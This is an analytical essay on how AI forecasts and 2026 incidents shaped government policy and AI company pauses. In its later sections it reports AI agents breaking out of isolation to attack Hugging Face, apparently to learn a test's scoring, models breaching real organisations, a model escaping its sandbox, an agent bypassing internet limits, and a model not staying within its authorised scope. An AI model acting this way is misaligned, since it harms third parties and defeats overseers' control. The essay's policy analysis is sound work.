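The AI Futures Project told a story that was faster than its own median forecasts because it chose the most likely event at each step. This method can make the whole story too fast, since it leaves out interruptions that are individually unlikely. The project gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30 percent chance of happening. A story made up of the most likely events would include none of them, but if the three are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent.

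A careful reader could have worked this out, but busy officials are more likely to remember the title. One reader told Kokotajlo that the group had become known for 2027, and suggested putting a record of its changing estimates on the front page.

Good forecasters revise their estimates often, as the superforecasters did in the ACE tournament. But an adviser who has repeated a date to colleagues may be embarrassed when the forecaster changes it, and may trust the next forecast less. Judging the forecaster only by the direction of one revision would be a mistake. Marcus wrote that Kokotajlo had come to agree that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade, but by August 2026 Kokotajlo was telling Lawfare that even 2030 seemed a bit late for superintelligence. If Marcus described Kokotajlo's earlier view correctly, an official who put the scenario aside when the dates moved later would soon have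 had reason to reconsider it.

### From a prediction to a plan

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*. It is also a detailed scenario, but this time the authors describe what they think governments should do. They assume that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in about 2030 and explain how to delay it until 2040. They compare five options for the United States, from fastest to slowest:

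| Plan | What the United States does | Deal with China |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races as fast as it can | No |
| C | Slows down by a few months, using up some of its lead | No |
| B | Also slows China down, with strict export controls, sabotage or even military strikes | No |
| A | Builds more powerful AI slowly, under rules that both countries can verify | Yes |
| S | Shuts down the development of more powerful AI | Yes |

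Under Plan A, all new AI chips would go to data centres that inspectors from several countries could monitor. Companies would publish everything they did to train new models, but not the finished models. Data centres used only to answer customers' questions could stay private, because slow connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training. If the deal collapsed, the governments would destroy the data centres built under it. Otherwise, Kokotajlo warns, the race would resume with perhaps 100 times as much computing power, which he guesses would make AI research about 10 times as fast.

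The plan addresses Vance's objection much more directly than *AI 2027* did. He didn't know whether China would pause, and inspectors could tell him. But he would first have to agree to open America's most advanced AI research to its main rival. Kokotajlo has also come to regret that nothing important happens in the scenario until the two countries reach a deal. He now thinks serious regulation at home would be easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely, whereas opponents say America can't act until China does.

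Kokotajlo and his co-authors did not expect to be well received. According to Axios' *First look*, he said it was still good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". When a reader asked whom the group was trying to reach, it said its first priority was to be correct and its second was to explain its ideas to a wide audience. Reaching powerful people was "maybe third priority", though the group does talk to people in government. It thought this strategy had worked so far.

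Another reader objected that this was a strange order for people who thought the world might have only a few years. Kokotajlo replied that the group had always said it didn't know when AGI would come, and that other people would probably do advocacy better than he would. *AI 2027* did reach Vance, but the group couldn't control what he took from it. Czech Priorities, which made the refugee forecast, began by asking ministries what they needed to decide, so it was more likely to answer the questions that mattered to them.

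Third parties could turn forecasts into policy advice. In one recent competition, organisers gave entrants forecasts about five AI topics and a four-page template like the ones officials use to advise political leaders. They received 29 entries, each with options and a recommendation. The organisers planned to pass the best entries to decision-makers, but it is too early to say whether anyone will act on them.

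### An essay, a trend and an official report

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published the long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought AGI by 2027 was plausible. He was firmer about China, arguing that America had to stay ahead and stop Chinese spies from stealing its AI secrets. He expected the government to take charge eventually. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The commission may have got the idea from him, but Washington already thought about technology this way. Congress didn't adopt the recommendation.

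METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a measurement rather than a scenario. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, a time horizon of one hour would grow to about 17 hours in a year. A minister can understand this quickly, and METR can revise it without being accused of postponing a predicted catastrophe. Government has used the measure too, as the UK's AI Security Institute made its own estimate of the trend in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). But the trend doesn't tell a minister which policy to choose.

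Officials can also encounter a trend after someone else has extrapolated it. *AI 2027* used METR's early results in one of its two forecasts of when AI would outperform the best programmers. A critic complained that this method predicted AGI within a few years almost regardless of the starting point. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, admitted that it had built this forecast in a "quick-and-dirty way" and said that its views depended more on the other one.

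The *International AI Safety Report* has the best official credentials. The British government commissioned it after the first international summit on AI safety in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it, and about 30 countries, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, nominated experts to advise him. An official can cite it without having to defend its authors, which is harder with an online scenario. But the report summarises evidence without recommending policies, which made it easier for so many governments to agree.

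The clearest link between the international report and a law is in California. In 2024, the state's legislators passed an AI safety bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the international report, and the state then passed a less strict law that makes large AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The legislators were already willing to regulate, since they had passed the 2024 bill months before the first full international report came out. If the international report had any influence, it was probably on which rules Newsom would accept.

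### What moved governments

In mid-2025, Congress came close to stopping states from passing such laws for ten years. Technology companies lobbied hard for this moratorium, which can help explain how the proposal got so far. Transformer reported that the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, said it would spend a seven-figure sum on advertisements supporting it. But several Republican senators objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium despite the lobbying.

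At the June hearing, Clark said that very powerful AI was so close that states should keep the option of regulating it if Congress didn't. Seth Moulton, a Democrat, said he hoped this would inform his colleagues' votes later that week. This is a rare case of a legislator citing a forecast while the decision was still open. But Moulton had criticised the moratorium before Clark answered, and nothing in the exchange suggests that the forecast changed anyone's vote. Other opponents of the moratorium had reasons that had little to do with AGI, such as protecting consumers.

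The White House continued to resist binding rules. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing officials to challenge state AI laws, but New York passed its own AI safety law. If a leader mainly fears that regulation would help China, a warning that AI will soon be very powerful isn't obviously a reason to accept binding rules.

Public opinion probably helped the states. Beall told the committee that polls showed Americans were worried about AI and wanted federal guardrails. But politicians may lose few votes by ignoring a widespread but mild concern. The AI Futures Project predicted that only 4 percent of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll, and pointed out that 1 percent had recently named climate change.

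In 2026, members of Congress began to talk more about events that had already happened. At a roundtable in April, many worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from most customers because of its hacking abilities. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to the Office of Rep. Dave Min. In July, Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced a bill that would let the government order dangerous AI systems shut down. They did so in light of OpenAI's admission that its models had hacked another company, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Lieu's office.

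On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made the most drastic proposal, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until regulations are in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026), an AI-generated summary. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. In Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar justifies the proposal by saying that almost every few days there is more news of companies admitting that their models have escaped control or defied orders.

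Sen. Bernie Sanders relies more on what AI's builders say. When an Anthropic researcher quit with a warning about human extinction, Sanders told the public "that is why" he would soon introduce a ban, according to Common Dreams. But he had announced the bill about a week earlier, so the warning can't have been the original reason. *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, from Sanders's office, also quotes predictions about lost jobs from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

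These predictions are forecasts too, but without probabilities or a record of accuracy. Sanders seems to value them because they come from people with an interest in selling AI. A legislator may find such an admission much more useful for persuading voters than a well-calibrated estimate from someone they have never heard of.

Sanders arranged a briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, and by Ajeya Cotra, who is known for her forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive (The Next Web, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). The briefing came too late to affect Sanders's own bill, but it could have mattered more to other senators, who hadn't committed themselves.

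Trump made two AI agreements later that month. He and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). He then signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

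The accord's timing fits the summer's incidents better than it fits any forecast, since people had been publishing alarming forecasts for more than two years. Lobbying and Trump's dislike of regulation could both explain why it is voluntary. The channel with China resembles the dialogue that Beall had proposed 15 months earlier, but governments often set up such channels after a scare, and the two leaders were also negotiating over trade. The channel is also much weaker than the inspections in Plan A, because talking to Chinese officials might make Vance a little more confident about what they would do but wouldn't let him check whether they did it.

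Forecasts may still have affected how politicians understood the incidents. When an AI system hacks another company, someone who has already read about AI escaping human control might see an early case of something much worse, rather than an ordinary security failure. Moran had asked about automated AI research a year before he co-sponsored the shutdown bill, so he may have been readier than most to act when the incident happened. Researchers could test this by comparing how legislators who had and hadn't heard such forecasts responded to the same incident. They would have to account for legislators who were already worried being more likely to seek the forecasts out.

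## What AI company leaders knew and what they did

Politicians who reacted to the misbehaviour of AI systems in 2026 relied mostly on what the companies had told them. The companies' leaders had seen more of the evidence, and several had been warning about catastrophe for years, but they kept building more powerful systems. Many critics conclude that these leaders need different incentives, which no forecasting tool can provide.

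### The case that leaders already know enough

The critics argue that AI company leaders believe AI could be catastrophic, have the best evidence about it, and have carried on regardless. If all that is true, telling them more about the danger seems pointless.

AI company leaders have said that the danger is extreme. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no probability and no call to stop developing AI, so someone who put the risk at 1 percent could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 50 percent.

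The companies also have evidence that nobody else can collect. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown that September. Karpf adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei wasn't concerned enough to delay the sale. It went ahead in November and raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei himself has acknowledged the pull of money, describing the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap" in a January 2026 essay, according to Quartz.

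But the critics' conclusion also assumes that anyone who believed in the danger and cared about it would stop. Amodei doesn't accept this, and argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI, and that a careful company near the front can make its rivals more careful. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

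Whether Anthropic improves its rivals' safety more than it speeds them up is a question of fact, and the answer could matter more to Amodei's decisions than a forecast about any particular model. If it mostly speeds them up, a leader who cared only about safety might close the company. But finding out would require knowing how AI would have developed without Anthropic, and no forecasting record can show that.

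Amodei's belief also suits his company's finances. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that companies can build AI safely. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they can't, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out.

Altman made a similar argument in private before there was any revenue to protect. In May 2015, he emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The two men founded OpenAI with others later that year, and the email became public through Musk's lawsuit against it. The email suggests that distrust of rivals came before the revenue. But Altman was trying to interest Musk in a new project, so he had a reason to choose persuasive arguments even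 in private.

### What leaders learned late

AI company leaders have better evidence than anyone else, but it is often late or ambiguous. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was attacked between 11 and 13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

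METR investigated the incident and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Companies can know about an incident before they disclose it, so the disclosure date doesn't show when Anthropic's leaders found out.

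Deliberate tests can also leave leaders unsure. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" over whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. The models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and its results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. At the rate METR measured, the length of task that leading models can complete would quadruple during a six-month study.

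Some of this ignorance was a choice, because a company decides how many people watch its systems. According to UA.News, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and monitoring in the autumn of 2026, and began moving more than 100 other employees. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It could presumably have found many of them earlier if it had looked, so a leader can lack information because she had little incentive to collect it.

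Leaders also interpret the evidence differently. Altman said in November that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed that handing control to AI would be a terrible idea but differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Their disagreement suggests that access to a company's private evidence doesn't settle these questions.

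Amodei's view of a pause has changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made "little sense" in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn much more from current models, which can deceive and carry out cyberattacks.

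### What made them pause

One way to tell whether leaders lack information is to see how they respond when they get it. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly held back work they had planned.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety policy. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). Heath reported a broader pause on 18 August, after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the dates. Anthropic described its own summer pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

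OpenAI paused more work in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced this pause to an agent that bypassed limits on its internet access on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

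The dates in the table are when the company announced each step or the press reported it.

| Date in 2026 | What the company held back | Trigger | Stated reason | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI: internal work on Astra without stricter controls | Internal evaluation | Possible "Critical" hacking ability | Not given | No figure |
| 18 August | OpenAI: training to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Hugging Face attack | More resources for safety | Two weeks for the training; until 28 August for the large run | No figure |
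| 31 August | Anthropic: outside hacking tests and riskier kinds of training | Probably its own models' break-ins | Better alignment and security | Several weeks for the training | No figure |
| By 25 September | OpenAI: other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Incidents involving its agents | Safety and security work | Until it had more safeguards | "Real competitive cost", no figure |
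| 28 September | OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | Model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Open-ended | The planned October launch |
| 30 November | Anthropic: start of training for its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | Better security and alignment | At least six weeks | No figure |

OpenAI described the September pause as costly in an essay it published two months later, which The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises. It was still unclear at the start of December whether the pause had ended, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

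Incidents and the companies' own tests are the stated reasons for most of the pauses, and outside forecasts for none. This fits the information argument, because leaders changed their plans when they learned something about their own systems. But a public incident also brings embarrassment and the threat of lawsuits and regulation. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI had reason to pause in August even if its leaders' view of the danger hadn't changed.

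GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test of whether a measurement can change what a company does, and it is the strongest case here that one did. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, so we know roughly what it would otherwise have done. The tests came before the decision, and at first only OpenAI knew the results. But we have no private record of what its leaders were thinking, and after such a bad summer, releasing a model that ignored its limits might have been bad for business too.

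Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic had also withheld Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities, from February to June. In October, Amodei wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If he is right, the delay set Anthropic back substantially. It could accept that because it was ahead, much as the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model can give up some of its lead for safety. A company that was behind might have released the model despite the same test results.

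The November delay is harder to interpret. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check when training begins. However, the company mentioned the delay in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The prospectus's stated reason, protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft, also suits shareholders. Anthropic kept shipping products meanwhile, and its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but they don't seem to have seen it as a serious loss.

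Pressure from staff may also have contributed. In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz says the signatories mostly want AI to progress at least as fast as their opponents do, and want to avoid only an extreme acceleration. He quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing pausing to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket to the car.

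Amodei adopted the phrase in his September essay, published days after Anthropic researchers warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. Altman said pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI for weeks. The incidents happened over the same period, so we can't tell from the timing how much influence the employees had. Some of that influence would also come from information, since employees see evidence that the public doesn't.

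AI company leaders did some forecasting. Amodei writes that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. This forecast seems to have influenced him, but he made it himself by extrapolating from an incident, and he gives no probability. A forecasting tool could estimate whether 6 months or 3 years was more plausible, based on how fast such abilities have grown and how quickly defenders have responded.

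### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

A company can also decide in advance what it will do if a test comes out badly. Anthropic did this in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy required the company to add stricter safeguards if a model crossed certain capability thresholds, and to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

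Leaders agree to such a rule before they know which product it will delay, so when the result arrives, staff don't have to persuade them from scratch that it matters. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better safeguards. In May 2025, it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which are designed mainly to prevent people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons.

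How a rule treats uncertainty can matter as much as the threshold it sets. Suppose a company sets a limit of 50 on a test of dangerous knowledge, and a model scores 45 with a margin of error of 10. The company would not have to add safeguards if its rule requires them only when a model is clearly above 50, but it would if the rule requires them unless the model is clearly below 50. Anthropic says it took the second, more cautious approach when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it acted because it could not rule out "Critical" ability.

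In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. It gave three reasons: ambiguous test results made it hard to convince others of the danger, the political climate had turned against regulation, and Anthropic could not meet the strictest requirements alone. The company cites a RAND report that says protecting a model's weights from the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably require government help.

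According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the main justification for the new policy was a collective action problem, because the overall risk depends on what every leading developer does and Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months.

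The change disappointed people who had thought the pledge was binding. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, an Anthropic employee says that the company had always been free to revise its commitments if rivals didn't match them, but accepts that it had let people think otherwise. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company was right to admit that it wasn't ready to make a binding commitment, but says that it has basically given up on hard commitments and will instead rely on arguments it finds reasonable.

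Anthropic says it could manage the ASL-3 safeguards, but that stricter levels might have been impossible without cooperation from its rivals or the government. The rule therefore tied the company's decisions to measurements while those decisions were fairly easy to carry out, and the company changed the rule before following it became very difficult. This fits the incentive argument. Yet nine months later, Anthropic said it was delaying a training run, though no pledge required it to. A company can evidently pause without a rule, but it can also end the pause whenever it likes.

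### Asking rivals to slow down too

In June 2026, Anthropic called on AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

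Amodei went further on 12 September. He said that the growing ability of AI to build AI and the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that companies had to slow down, and proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress.
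3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei thinks competition law could block part of the second step, since rivals who agree to slow down together might be breaking the law.

Altman agreed the same day and said that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express reports that he wrote the next day that companies didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to start work. Hassabis also agreed that a slower pace was needed. Musk wrote, "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety concerns.

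These replies required little sacrifice, and some may have had other motives behind them. Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Altman also told *Fortune* that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to sell shares to the public that year because of safety concerns. But International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that OpenAI's finance chief had told staff a month earlier that 2027 was the earliest likely date for the sale, so the safety concerns may not have changed the plan.

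OpenAI explained its difficulty more clearly in November, when it said it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. This is the problem in the earlier example of two companies that would both rather pause together but can't trust each other to do it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, proposes shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

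OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word in a text. A model that always gave the correct word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. OpenAI promised to publish its progress, although rivals could learn from it. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. They also come from OpenAI's internal code, so rivals and other outsiders can't check them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

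Evaluators inside the companies could provide more information. Anthropic agreed to assessments by METR in October, and in November METR reported that AI was helping the company's models improve nearly twice as fast. Rivals and governments might not have believed this if Anthropic alone had announced it. But Mowshowitz says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei compares such evaluators to the officials who work inside banks. Karpf objects that those officials have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties.

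Amodei would accept a much longer wait between models if every company had to follow it. He wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, and work on safety and security is exempt. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models follow once AI can fully improve itself, as he assumes, Anthropic's waits would add up to 84 days at most, while the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months. Amodei thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and only the law would come close to that.

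### Which decisions needed what

OpenAI seems to have lacked information during the July test that led to the Hugging Face attack. It gained nothing from letting its agents attack another company, and it moved to contain them once it knew about the attack. Better monitoring would have helped more than a forecast about AI in general. Anthropic's uncertainty about biological weapons also comes from a real lack of knowledge, though a company under less pressure could wait for a study to finish before training the next model.

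Money is the simpler explanation for Anthropic's decision to sell its shares as planned and for the limits on evaluators' access. Probably no forecast about AI risk would have changed either decision, because Amodei had already said publicly that the risk was serious. Money probably also explains the neglect of security before the autumn, since Anthropic could have moved those engineers sooner.

Some departures from the companies lend this view some support. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very powerful AI, resigned in 2024 and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested and warned that AI could kill everyone, according to NDTV. Both had inside knowledge and decided differently from their employers. But many colleagues with similar knowledge stayed, and employees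 who leave in protest are more likely to explain their decision publicly.

The decision to drop the pledge in February, the 14-day wait and OpenAI's proposal for shared standards seem to stem more from a lack of assurance about rivals. Leaders have a reason to exaggerate this problem, though, because saying you are waiting for your competitors sounds better than saying you want to beat them. If OpenAI adopted a verifiable 60-day wait and Anthropic then extended its own to match, that would be good evidence that distrust had been holding Anthropic back. If Anthropic kept to 14 days, the incentive argument would look much stronger.
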